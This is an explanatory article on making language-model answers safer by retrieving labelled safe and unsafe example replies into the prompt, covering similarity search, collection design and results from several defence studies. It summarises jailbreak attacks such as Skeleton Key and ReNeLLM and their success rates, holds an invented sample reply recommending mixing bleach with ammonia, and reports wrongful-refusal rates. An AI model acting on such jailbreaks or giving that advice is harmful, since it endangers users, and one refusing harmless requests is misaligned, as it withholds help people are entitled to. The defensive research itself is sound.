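# Retrieving Similar Safe and Unsafe Examples to Make a Language Model's Answers Safer

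## What the technique does and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that continues text. Its answer depends on all the text it receives, called the prompt. Retrieving safety examples means adding relevant past cases to the prompt to get safer answers. An operator keeps a collection of past requests, each stored with its reply and a label that marks the reply as safe or unsafe. When a new request arrives, software searches the collection for similar cases and copies a few into the prompt before the request. The technique doesn't retrain the model, so its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same.

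The method relies on in-context learning. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a model's ability to perform a new task after seeing a few worked examples of it in the prompt. Research papers usually call these examples demonstrations. In this method, each example is a past request and its reply.

The choice of examples can affect a model's accuracy considerably. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 five different random sets of examples for deciding whether a film review was favourable, and its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They proposed selecting the stored examples most similar to each new input instead of choosing at random, an idea safety researchers later adopted.

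### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a household assistant which cleaning products they must never mix. The question is harmless and a good answer might prevent an injury, but the assistant might cause one if it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia to make a stronger cleaner.

The system first uses a separate model, called a sentence encoder, to turn the question into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text. The encoder is trained to give texts with related meanings similar embeddings. The operator has already converted every stored request with the same encoder.

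The system then compares the question's embedding with that of each stored request. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the question's embedding is (3, 4) and a stored request's is (4, 3), the products add up to 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A stored request at (4, −3) scores 0. The system ranks the stored requests by this score and keeps the top few, which is called "nearest-neighbour retrieval".

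A system that uses both safe and unsafe examples has to rank the two groups separately, because a single search could easily return four of one kind and none of the other. The nearest safe example might be a question about using bleach and vinegar together on shower mould, where the assistant advised against it because the two release chlorine gas, and suggested using one product, rinsing, and opening a window. The nearest unsafe example might be a request for a tougher toilet cleaner, where the assistant recommended adding ammonia to the bleach.

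The safe and unsafe examples both go into the prompt, each with its label and a reason for that label. The unsafe reply recommends a mixture that gives off toxic chloramine vapour, while the safe reply names the gas and offers another way to do the job. The prompt begins with an instruction to follow the safe example and avoid the unsafe one, and it ends with the new question.

Then the model writes its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With C for the examples, x for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer y, Liu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a product:

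p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, x, y₁, y₂) × …

C appears in every factor, so the examples can change the probability of every token. The formula doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the good example or that it won't pick up something from the bad one. When the next person asks about a parking fine, the system replaces the examples about bleach with others.

The written reasons differ from chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer. In the format Luo and colleagues describe, each example gives a query, then a rationale, then an answer, and the model tends to write its own rationale before answering. A written reason comes after a stored reply and explains why that reply was judged unsafe. It can help the model even if the model writes out no reasoning of its own. A designer can use either or both.

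### Three things called a pair

Papers in this area talk constantly about pairs, and they mean at least three different things.

A preference pair is one request with two replies, one better than the other. For the cleaning question, the better reply might list the dangerous combinations, while the worse one says that all household products are safe to mix. Developers mostly use such pairs to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and developers adjust the model toward the ones people prefer.

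A contrastive pair is one safe and one unsafe example shown together, normally involving different requests. The shower mould and toilet cleaner examples make such a pair. *ATHENA* (Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs like this and illustrates them with a driving example. Because the requests differ as well as the replies, the model has to infer which difference determined the labels, and the reasons attached to the examples help it do so.

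Look-alike requests are two requests in similar words that need opposite treatment. For example, a parent might ask which cleaning products make poison gas because there is a toddler in the house, while someone else might ask because they want to hurt a neighbour. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a safety memory from this contrast. Each entry holds the conditions for blocking a harmful request and the conditions for allowing a harmless one that resembles it. In their example, the entry blocks requests that use fiction or research as a pretext for getting operational detail about weapons, and allows similarly worded requests to brainstorm defensive safety protocols.

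A collection could contain thousands of contrastive pairs, each showing a good reply beside a bad one, and still have no look-alike requests. It would show the model many bad replies but give it little evidence about when to decline. Preference data has a similar gap if nobody chose the requests to show which ones the model should answer and which it should decline.

### Fixed examples and retrieved ones

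The simplest version of example-based safety does no searching. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in-context defence, which puts the same one or two harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, before every user request. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful prompts, and got the refusals by giving those requests directly to Vicuna, an open chat model.

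They then measured how often jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, produced harmful content. One attack appended a string of characters that an optimisation program had found using other models. Against Vicuna, it succeeded 60% of the time with no defence, 12% with one example refusal in the prompt and 4% with two. Against Llama-2, its success rate fell from 21% to zero. Adding two short examples increased Vicuna's running time by about 2% and GPT-4's by less than 1%.

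The defence worked less well against other attacks. In one, another language model keeps rewriting the request until some version gets through. Two refusals reduced this attack's success rate against Vicuna only from 59% to 48%. When the attackers ran their optimisation against the defended model itself, average success across three open models fell only from 65% to 40%. These are 2023 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Wei and colleagues also say the defence doesn't harm ordinary use, based on a language-understanding benchmark and a test of conversational quality. Neither is designed to measure wrongful refusal, where the model declines a request it should have answered. Wrongful refusal could affect users like the parent with the toddler.

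Fixed examples have a more basic limit. Two refusals about unrelated crimes, placed before the cleaning question, show the model how to decline but contain nothing about bleach. Fixed examples have the same limit against attacks that differ from the stored ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested the fixed refusals against Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that stood in for a newly discovered one. The attack's average success rate across three models fell from 53.4% to 40.6%, but on one of them, Qwen, it rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. With four examples written for the attack being tested, the average in their tests dropped below 10%. An operator cannot include four examples for every known attack in every prompt, and so needs a way to find the four relevant ones.

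The effect of adding examples also depends on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined fixed examples with two styles of system prompt. Adding examples raised the safety rate by 2.0% on average when the system prompt gave the model a role ("you are a safe AI assistant"), but lowered it by 6.6% when the system prompt set a task ("generate safe responses"). They attribute the gain to examples reinforcing the role, and the loss to examples drawing attention away from the task instruction. Retrieved examples occupy the same place in the prompt as fixed ones, so they may well have the same problem, whatever its cause.

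### Fine-tuning and filters

Fine-tuning means further training on chosen data, which changes the model's weights. Its forms include RLHF and training directly on exemplary replies. Examples in the prompt can imitate much of this effect. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) put three fixed question-and-answer examples in the prompt of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using the version that had not been trained as an assistant. Its average safety score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 2.12 to 4.17 out of 5. Prompting still trailed fine-tuned models at multi-turn dialogue and at following detailed instructions, so it works poorly as a full replacement for fine-tuning.

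The better argument for using examples is that operators can fix problems quickly. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) consider an operator who discovers, after release, a new class of inputs that produces unsafe replies. Fixing this by fine-tuning takes new data and another round of training. With retrieval, the operator adds examples to the collection and can delete them if they work badly, but every request then requires a search and a longer prompt. Retrieval can also be combined with fine-tuning. Meade and colleagues found that retrieved examples reduced toxic replies even from Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's output.

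A filter, by contrast, only sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, and something else does the writing. MEMBRANE is a filter that passes requests it judges safe to the model and refuses the others before they reach it. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes another filter, built at Meta, which resembles the cleaning-product walk-through closely enough that it could be mistaken for the same technique. It embeds the incoming prompt, finds the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe entries, and gives all four to a language model. That model produces a single token, from which the system reads the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

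A perfect filter on incoming requests would let the cleaning question through, and the assistant could still recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. A filter on outgoing replies could block that recommendation, but the user would still have no list of products to keep apart. Retrieved examples influence how the model writes its answer, including whether it helps, redirects or declines. Good classification scores for a filter are therefore evidence that the search finds useful neighbours, but not that a model writes a better answer with those neighbours in its prompt.

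### Which studies show the model unsafe replies

In this literature, "unsafe" can describe either the request or the reply. Here it describes the reply, so a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a refusal is a safe example. By that definition, the dialogue-safety study and Safety Context Retrieval retrieve only safe examples, although most of the requests in them are alarming. Among the studies that use retrieval to steer a model's behavior, only ATHENA also retrieves unsafe examples.

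| Study | How examples reach the prompt | What the examples contain | What the system produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context defence, Wei and colleagues | Same ones every time | Harmful requests with refusals | An answer |
| Dialogue safety, Meade and colleagues | Retrieved | Unsafe dialogues with safe replies | An answer |
| Safety Context Retrieval, Chen and colleagues | Retrieved | Harmful requests with safe replies | An answer |
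| ATHENA, Sadhu and colleagues | Retrieved | Safe and unsafe past cases, with reasons | An agent's actions and final answer |
| Class-RAG, Chen and colleagues | Retrieved | Safe and unsafe prompts with explanations, no replies | A safe or unsafe label |
| MEMBRANE, Choi and colleagues | Retrieved | Conditions for blocking and for allowing | Pass or block |

ATHENA's cases are also records of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The unsafe cases involve actions such as changing a car's speed. Applying ATHENA's results to an assistant that only answers questions, such as ones about bleach, means assuming that the results also hold for models that don't take actions. None of the other studies in the table tests that assumption.

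## Building the collection of safe and unsafe examples

A retrieval system can only show the model examples that someone has stored, so the operator who chooses those examples decides much of what the assistant will answer, often long in advance.

### What an entry contains

At a minimum, an entry needs a request and a reply. Chen and colleagues store nothing else in Safety Context Retrieval, which can do without labels because all its replies are safe. A collection that mixes safe and unsafe replies has to label each one, and a few more fields make the label useful later. Here is an invented entry for the household assistant, recording the bad advice about toilet cleaner:

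| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "My toilet cleaner isn't strong enough. What can I add to the bleach?" |
| Context | Home-cleaning assistant for the general public; first message of the conversation |
| Reply | "Add some ammonia. The two together will shift almost anything." |
| Label | Unsafe |
| Reason for the label | Bleach and ammonia give off toxic chloramine vapour. The question was harmless and deserved an answer: a warning against mixing, and one product to use on its own. |
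| Author | Reply: the assistant. Label and reason: a reviewer with chemistry training. |
| Date | Reply: 3 March 2026. Label: 10 March 2026. |

If a question about bleach is labelled "unsafe" with no reason given, the model might learn to refuse questions about bleach, when the fault lay in the advice. Including the reason prevents this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing AI alignment with judging, describes a similar practice in courts, in which a judge gives reasons for a decision and later judges draw on them when they treat the case as a precedent.

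Context needs its own field because the same request can call for different replies in different contexts. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed legal experts a question from someone who runs a mobile game company and wants a legal strategy. The experts' view of a suitable reply depended on where the company operates, whether children play its games and what data it collects, but the question included only some of these details.

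The author and date help an operator maintain the collection, for example by finding every label that one careless reviewer assigned or every label older than a policy change.

### Where entries come from

Public datasets are the quickest source. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 harmful requests, with refusals, from the WildJailbreak dataset. With a public dataset, though, somebody else has chosen the requests and decided what a good reply looks like. A set of harmful requests also won't contain the toilet-cleaner case, where an innocent question got a dangerous answer.

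Logged failures fit the product better because they come from its own users, but they first have to be detected. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) automate the detection. One call to a language model classifies each request as benign or as a type of attack, and another scores the reply for harmfulness from 1 to 10. If a request classed as an attack gets a reply scoring 7 or more, the system writes a new defence and stores it.

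This procedure would miss the toilet-cleaner failure, because the system ignores requests it has classed as benign. It would also miss every wrongful refusal, because a refusal scores 1. The memory would therefore record only failures where the model was too helpful. An operator who relies on logs should also collect complaints about refusals and store the corrected answers as safe examples.

A third option is to have a model write the replies and people check them. Chen and colleagues generate refusals to new attacks automatically and expect to need only "minimal human auditing", although they acknowledge that the generated replies are sometimes poor. Light checking may be enough for refusals, which contain few facts to get wrong, but an answer about which chemicals are safe to combine needs a reviewer who knows chemistry.

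Experts or members of a community can also decide cases themselves. This is the slowest source, but it makes people state and defend a standard. With the other sources, the standard comes from whoever made the dataset or from the model that wrote the refusals.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Feng and colleagues split the work between experts and the public. They began with 33 legal questions, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, and in August 2023 held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five types of reply to each question:

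- a warning that the question breaks the content policy
- a refusal that recommends a professional
- a general answer
- a specific answer that cites facts, such as the relevant laws
- a follow-up question

An expert counted a type of answer as appropriate if they had no concerns about a member of the public reading it. They then explained which facts in the case had mattered.

GPT-4 used those facts to write new cases, varying one fact at a time. For the game company, one fact was whether its advertisers collected data about players. In one version they collected nothing, in another they collected data for themselves, and in a third they shared it with the company. In the last stage, paid members of the public corrected versions that made no sense. They also rated each of the five replies on three five-point scales, for how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm the rater, and how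 likely it was to harm other people who asked the same question.

Scales like these can preserve disagreement that a single label would hide. A reply averages 3 whether ten people all rate it 3 or five rate it 1 and five rate it 5, but in the second case half of them think the reply is clearly wrong. The separate question about other people also helps, because someone may find an answer harmless to themselves and still worry about others reading it.

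Feng and colleagues say that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people have no firm view about it. They don't say how to turn the ratings into a label, and they were still looking for a way to tell when a case has enough ratings. It seems sensible to store the full set of ratings and keep disputed cases out of the searchable collection until someone with authority settles them. The reason field can then record the view that person rejected. Feng and colleagues don't report testing whether a model answers better with these cases in its prompt.

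Sometimes the disagreement is between groups, and more ratings will not settle it. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) use each group's own past decisions to decide new cases for that group. They worked with three Reddit communities, whose moderators had kept or removed comments, and two groups of raters with different personal experience of toxic content, who had scored posts for toxicity from 1 to 5. For each new case, software retrieved 15 similar cases that the same group had already decided. A person or a language model then marked which ones applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the outcome.

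Chen and Zhang compared giving the decider past cases with the usual approach of giving written guidelines. They measured accuracy as agreement with the group's own decisions. In four of the five groups, deciders were more accurate with past cases, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 for language models. In the fifth, the forum AmItheAsshole, neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the forum tolerates ambiguous posts.

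That is good evidence for letting a community's own decisions define the standard, but weaker evidence for putting those decisions in a prompt and hoping the model follows them. The people in the experiment also gave a second verdict, which they could reach however they liked after reading the cases. In the four groups where past cases had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written guidelines. Free verdicts did better only on AmItheAsshole, by 20 points.

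Examples in a prompt are like the cases in that second test, since nothing forces the model to follow them. However, Chen and Zhang ran that test only with people, because they couldn't fit all the cases into the language model's prompt. The tasks also required a decision or a score, which is different from writing a safe answer.

### How a collection of refusals performed

Safety Context Retrieval is the most thorough test of a collection that contains only safe replies. The collection starts with the 50,000 refusals from WildJailbreak. When someone reports a new attack pattern, the operator adds 100 harmful requests written in that pattern, each with a refusal. The system retrieves four entries for each incoming request.

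Chen and colleagues first checked whether the search could find a handful of new entries in a large collection. They varied the collection's size from 500 to 50,000 entries, added different numbers of entries for each of three attack patterns, and measured how often the top four results belonged to the right pattern. For two of the patterns, accuracy came close to 100% once the collection held 8 to 16 relevant entries. They attribute the third pattern's lower accuracy to similar entries already in the collection. An operator may therefore need to add only a dozen or so examples of an attack pattern before the search starts finding them.

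The average of below 10% with four relevant examples also comes from this preliminary study. The complete system did less well on one pattern. The figures below are average attack success rates across three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral:

| Attack pattern | No defence | Fixed refusals | Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
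| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

(The preliminary study gave 40.6% for fixed refusals against Skeleton Key. The difference comes from a slightly different score for Mistral.)

Skeleton Key was one of the two patterns for which the search almost always found the right examples, yet a fifth of the attacks still succeeded, and a third did on Qwen. So finding the right examples isn't enough if the model doesn't follow them. Relevance still matters. When Chen and colleagues used fixed refusals written for ReNeLLM against Skeleton Key, 42.5% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than with the general refusals.

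The researchers also tested four older attacks, which they expected the starting collection to cover. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 29.8% to 45.4% with no defence, from 9.9% to 21.5% with fixed refusals, and from 2.5% to 15.9% with retrieved refusals. For every attack, the average was lower with retrieved refusals than with fixed ones.

Retrieving four examples instead of two lowered the average attack success rate on Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM slightly, from 18.5% to 16.2%. The search model nearly doubled the graphics memory the system needed, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, and a standard knowledge test took 81.4 seconds to run instead of 48.9. Chen and colleagues at one point call the overhead "negligible", which is hard to reconcile with these measurements.

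Chen and colleagues' prompt also introduces the retrieved refusals as "examples of what you should not do" and then labels each one a "Safe Example". A model could reasonably take that as an instruction not to refuse. The defence worked anyway, but they didn't test clearer wording, which might fix some of the remaining failures.

The larger limitation is that this experiment tests the system only against attacks the operator already knows about. For each attack pattern, Chen and colleagues stored 100 samples and tested on another 100 of the same kind. They acknowledge that the system may perform poorly against patterns unlike any in its collection, and that the search may retrieve the wrong entries when a request is ambiguous.

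### Adding requests that deserve an answer

A nearest-neighbour search returns the closest entries even when none of them is close. If the collection contains only refusals, every prompt will include four refusals, even when a parent asks which cleaning products make poison gas. The prompt then contains no example of a good answer to such a question.

Chen and colleagues argue that the refusals do little harm to ordinary requests. In their tests, the average score stayed the same on general knowledge, fell by 1.2 points on school mathematics and rose by 3.6 points on programming. But they didn't test whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. One of their sample questions is about which blood vessels pass through a salivary gland, and a test made of such questions can't detect wrongful refusals because nobody would mistake them for requests to help with a crime.

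Hu and Hooi did run one, using XSTest, a set of safe requests worded to look dangerous. Their system wrongly refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory and 9.6% after it had stored defences against four families of attack. They nevertheless write in the abstract that wrongful refusals don't increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi blame the classifier, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" (a programmer's term for stopping a program) for attacks. That explanation is incomplete, because the classifier can make mistakes with an empty memory too, but they have no effect until there is a stored defence to apply. The result comes from one small model and a system that stores rules instead of example replies, so it only suggests what might happen with a collection of refusals.

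The obvious remedy is to store refused requests alongside similar ones that were answered. A collection that includes a refusal to help someone poison a neighbour should also include an answer telling a worried parent which products to keep apart. Feng and colleagues devised their method for writing new cases to widen coverage, but it would also suit this purpose well. A designer could start from a refused request, change one fact at a time, ask reviewers when the right reply changes, and store the cases on either side of that change. None of these studies tests what proportion of the collection should be answered requests.

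Variety matters in the replies as well. The sample refusals that Chen and colleagues print for one attack consist mostly of the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that." A model given four of these may copy their tone and length as well as the decision to refuse. The five reply types in *Case Repositories* give an operator more options, and a follow-up question or a general answer is often better than a refusal or a full answer. Hu and Hooi's refusal template is also more useful than a bare apology because it requires fewer than 80 words and a brief safe alternative.

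Operators should write safe replies in the voice they want the assistant to use and avoid obvious differences in style between safe and unsafe examples. If every safe reply is short and formal and every unsafe one is long and chatty, the model could learn to be short and formal.

### Storing whole examples or the lessons from them

The toilet-cleaner entry records a whole episode. An operator could instead store the lesson, which is never to suggest mixing bleach with another cleaner. The lesson takes up less of the prompt and also applies to drains and shower mould, but it omits the detail that would help the model recognize where it stops applying. Lawyers have long had both options, and Caputo quotes an old definition under which a precedent can serve as an example or as a rule.

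The best evidence for lessons comes from work on agents. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a memory of their earlier attempts at tasks such as finding information on a website. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task. On 684 web tasks, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time without memory, 42.1% with whole records of past attempts, and 48.8% with lessons.

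Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether failures are worth storing, a question that applies directly to unsafe examples. On 187 shopping tasks, agents using lessons from successes alone had a success rate of 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%. Adding failures to a memory of whole records raised the success rate by only 1.1 points, and adding them to a memory of reusable routines lowered it by 2.2 points. This fits the idea that a record of a mistake helps more when it comes with an explanation of what went wrong. ATHENA attaches such explanations to its stored cases. But the 3.2-point gain from lessons amounts to about six tasks, and the study measured whether agents completed the tasks, not whether they did so safely.

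The judge's accuracy is another reason for caution in borrowing from this work. The model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results, which is reassuring for shopping tasks. But in a safety collection, a judge that mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one could put that reply in the prompt as an example to follow.

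Hu and Hooi apply the idea of lessons to safety. Each of their rules describes a way of disguising a harmful request and instructs the model to refuse requests that use it. The rules leave out the topic, so one rule can cover the same disguise on any topic. The system began with no rules. With Gemini 3 Flash, attack success fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 attacks for each of four attack types. On Qwen 2.5, attack success rates ranged from 14.6% to 57.0% without a defence and from 0.4% to 3.5% with the system, including the early attacks that succeeded before it had any rules.

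These gains depended on a separate step that turns the matching rules into a decision to refuse or answer, and then instructs the model accordingly. When Hu and Hooi removed that step and left the rules in the prompt as reminders, the model went back to complying with attacks. Chen and Zhang similarly found that people gained little from past cases they were free to ignore. But Safety Context Retrieval reduced attacks substantially with only examples in the prompt, so enforcing a decision can't always be necessary.

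None of these papers compares how whole examples and lessons affect safety using the same model and cases. Rules look better at stopping a known type of attack, while whole examples look better at showing where a refusal should stop. An operator can store both, as ReasoningBank does by keeping each original record in the same file as the lessons drawn from it. An entry with a good reason field does much the same. The system can show the whole entry when the prompt has room and only the reason when it doesn't.

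### Updating and removing entries

Entries go out of date when a manufacturer changes a product, a legislature changes a law, the operator changes its policy or a community's standards shift. Chen and Zhang note that norms change as communities gain members, yet their method treats every past decision as correct. Without a way to retire old decisions, a forum could keep applying the standards of members who left years ago.

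The automated systems do little about this. Safety Context Retrieval and ReasoningBank only add entries. Hu and Hooi discard rules that duplicate existing ones and keep at most four per type of attack, but have no method for removing old rules or resolving conflicts between rules. They say it is an open question how well a large memory would work over a long period.

An operator can improve the collection fairly simply by using the search that serves users to compare stored requests with one another and list close matches with opposite labels. If the reason or context explains the difference, the examples are look-alikes and both should stay. Otherwise, one of them is probably wrong or out of date. The same search will find near-duplicates, which waste space when four versions of one example fill the prompt.

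When an entry no longer applies, it is better to take it out of the search and keep it on file with a note than to delete it. The next reviewer can then see what changed, and the operator can restore the entry if an old attack starts working again. Anyone who can edit the collection can change what the model reads before it answers, so the operator should restrict that access and log every change.

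## Finding the examples most similar to a request

Even the right example can help the model only if the search finds it among the thousands of others in the collection. This depends on how the search measures similarity, which part of the conversation it uses and how it treats the labels.

### Scoring the entries

Written as a formula, the cosine similarity between a request's embedding q and a stored entry's embedding e, each with n numbers, is:

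cos(q, e) = (q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(e₁² + … + eₙ²))

Because the formula divides by both lengths, only the direction of each embedding matters. Software can do that division in advance by scaling every embedding to a length of 1, after which the cosine is just the sum of the products. A system that uses both labels then works like this:

1. Before any request arrives, it embeds every stored request, scales the embedding to length 1 and saves it with its label.
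2. When a request arrives, it embeds and scales the new text with the same encoder.
3. It calculates the sum of products between the new embedding and each stored one.
4. It sorts the safe entries by score, and separately the unsafe ones.
5. It takes the top few from each list and discards any that score below a minimum.
6. If either list is now empty, it uses a fallback.
7. It copies the remaining examples into the prompt, followed by the request.

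Step 3 takes an ordinary processor well under a second. With 42,000 entries and 768 numbers in each embedding, a common size, it requires about 32 million multiplications.

In this invented example, each embedding has only three numbers and already has a length of 1. The request's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Entry | Label | Embedding | Products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
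| B | Unsafe | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.36 + 0.512 + 0 | 0.872 |
| C | Safe | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 0.80 + 0 | 0.80 |
| D | Safe | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 + 0 + 0 | 0.60 |

Some systems, such as Class-RAG, a filter from Chen and colleagues at Meta, rank entries by straight-line distance instead of cosine. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so both measures put the entries in the same order. If the embeddings aren't scaled to length 1, the orders can differ greatly. An entry at (6, 8, 0) points in the same direction as the request and has a cosine of 1, but it is 9 units away.

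### Choosing by label

The two best matches overall, A and B, are both unsafe, so a search that ignored labels would return them and show the model no good reply. Choosing the best match under each label instead gives A and C, a contrastive pair, although C is a weaker match than B.

ATHENA and Class-RAG both select examples by label. ATHENA takes the same number of top-ranked safe and unsafe records, and Class-RAG keeps safe and unsafe entries in separate libraries.

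An operator may also want to control how many of the safe examples are refusals, which the safe and unsafe labels don't show. In *In-Context Alignment*, Han (2023) retrieved examples for versions of Llama 2 that had not been trained as assistants. One test prompt asked for a brutal roast with swearing. The two most similar stored requests asked for a dirty joke and for help cursing someone, and the stored replies refused both. The next three were harmless requests with ordinary answers, including one that asked the model to meow like a cat. All five examples would probably be labeled safe, but when given them, the model sometimes wrote the roast and sometimes refused. Han suspects that the mix of refusals and answers caused the inconsistency.

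A minimum score creates a different problem. With a threshold of 0.85, A and B survive but C and D don't, and the model again sees only bad replies. The system could respond in several ways:

- accept a weaker match for the missing label, which here means using C at 0.80
- insert a general-purpose safe example that someone wrote in advance
- drop the unsafe examples as well and answer without any

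If C is about bleach and shower mould, accepting it is probably best, since a loosely related good answer still contains useful facts. If the closest safe entry is about parking fines, it makes more sense to drop all the examples. Keeping only the unsafe examples looks like the worst choice. *Delta-KNN* (2025), which tests ways of choosing examples for detecting Alzheimer's disease, offers some indirect evidence for this. Most methods did much worse with a single example than with none, which the paper attributes to one example showing only one of the two possible diagnoses. A balanced mix of both improved results.

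The right threshold depends on the encoder, because encoders spread their scores differently. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the model searched for rules about "unauthorized access to secure facilities". The top three results concerned bypassing safety mechanisms, exploiting security vulnerabilities and leaking secrets, and they scored 88.2%, 88.1% and 87.9%. A threshold of 88% would keep the second rule but discard the third, which scored only 0.2 points lower, even though the user had asked how to get a secure building's floor plan. An operator should therefore set the threshold from data. Reviewers can mark which retrieved entries are relevant for a few hundred real requests, and the operator can then see what each threshold would keep and lose. The operator has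 to repeat this process when the encoder changes.

### Matching words or meanings

Before embeddings became common, search engines ranked text mainly by the words it shared with the query, and many still do. The standard method is BM25, which gives an entry d this score for a query q:

score(q, d) = sum over each word t in q of IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the entry, |d| is the entry's length in words and L is the average length of an entry. IDF(t) is larger for words that few entries contain, so matching "ammonia" raises the score more than matching "cleaner". The constant k controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalises long entries.

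BM25 would easily match "Can I add ammonia to bleach?" with the stored toilet-cleaner case. It would have trouble with "Which things under my sink should I keep apart?", which shares no informative words with that case, but an encoder can match the two by meaning. BM25 is good at finding exact strings, such as a product code or the fixed wording of a known jailbreak. It also doesn't need a neural network, which can save a lot of memory. The search model in Safety Context Retrieval nearly doubled the memory the system used.

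Embeddings generally do better in tests. *MTRAG* (2025) is a benchmark of 110 conversations in which the system has to find passages that answer the user's questions. BM25 placed 20% of the relevant passages in its top five results when searching with the user's last message, and an embedding model placed 30%. These are reference passages, so the figures are weak evidence of how either method would do with safety examples. The dialogue-safety study, described below, compares the two methods more directly, and embeddings did better there too.

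The choice of encoder also matters, and training one on harmful content doesn't necessarily help it find better examples. Chen and colleagues compared a general search encoder with one that Meta had trained on content-moderation data. They disguised the test prompts with typing errors, stray punctuation and split words, which would also interfere with word matching. The general encoder had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.938 out of 1, against 0.912 for the moderation encoder. This score reflects both how many unsafe prompts the filter catches and how often it is right when it flags one.

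An operator can run both BM25 and an encoder and merge the results. AgentAuditor, a system for judging agents' behaviour, re-ranks its first results before using them. However, re-ranking cannot recover an entry that the first search missed, and embeddings also make mistakes when two requests look alike but need different answers.

### Which part of the conversation to search with

People rarely repeat the full context in a follow-up question. After asking about bleach, a user might write "And what about vinegar?", which on its own could be about salad dressing. But on *MTRAG*, searching with only the last message worked better than searching with the whole conversation. Including even a few earlier turns consistently lowered performance, often because the search kept returning the same passages as before.

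Results were better still when a language model read the conversation and rewrote the last message as a question that made sense by itself, such as "Is it safe to mix bleach with vinegar?" This raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 20% to 25% for BM25 and from 30% to 37% for the embedding model. The gain can be much larger when questions depend heavily on what came before. *Enhancing Conversational Search* (2023) reports that on QReCC, a set of conversational questions, BM25 scored 9.3 out of 100 with the original questions and 39.8 with human rewrites. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, multiplied by 100.

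Rewriting only partly solves the problem. With rewritten questions, the best search system on MTRAG found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones. *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search* (2022) notes that rewriting also adds delay and can lose information. It describes an alternative, training an encoder to embed whole conversations, which requires suitable training data. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (2025) compares one such encoder, ChatRetriever, with other systems.

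Losing information is a more serious problem for safety than for finding facts. Suppose a user complains at length about a neighbour and then asks, "Which of those two gives off more gas?" A rewriter might produce "Does bleach with ammonia or bleach with vinegar give off more gas?", which omits the neighbour. Searching with only the last message loses the same information, while searching with the full conversation might give it too little weight among everything else the user wrote. It would be sensible to instruct the rewriter to keep any stated purpose or threat. The system could also run a separate search on the user's earlier messages.

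### The 2023 dialogue-safety study

Meade and colleagues ran the first large test of retrieved safety examples. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because the models were weak by current standards and most had little or no safety training. But it compares more ways of choosing examples than later safety studies do.

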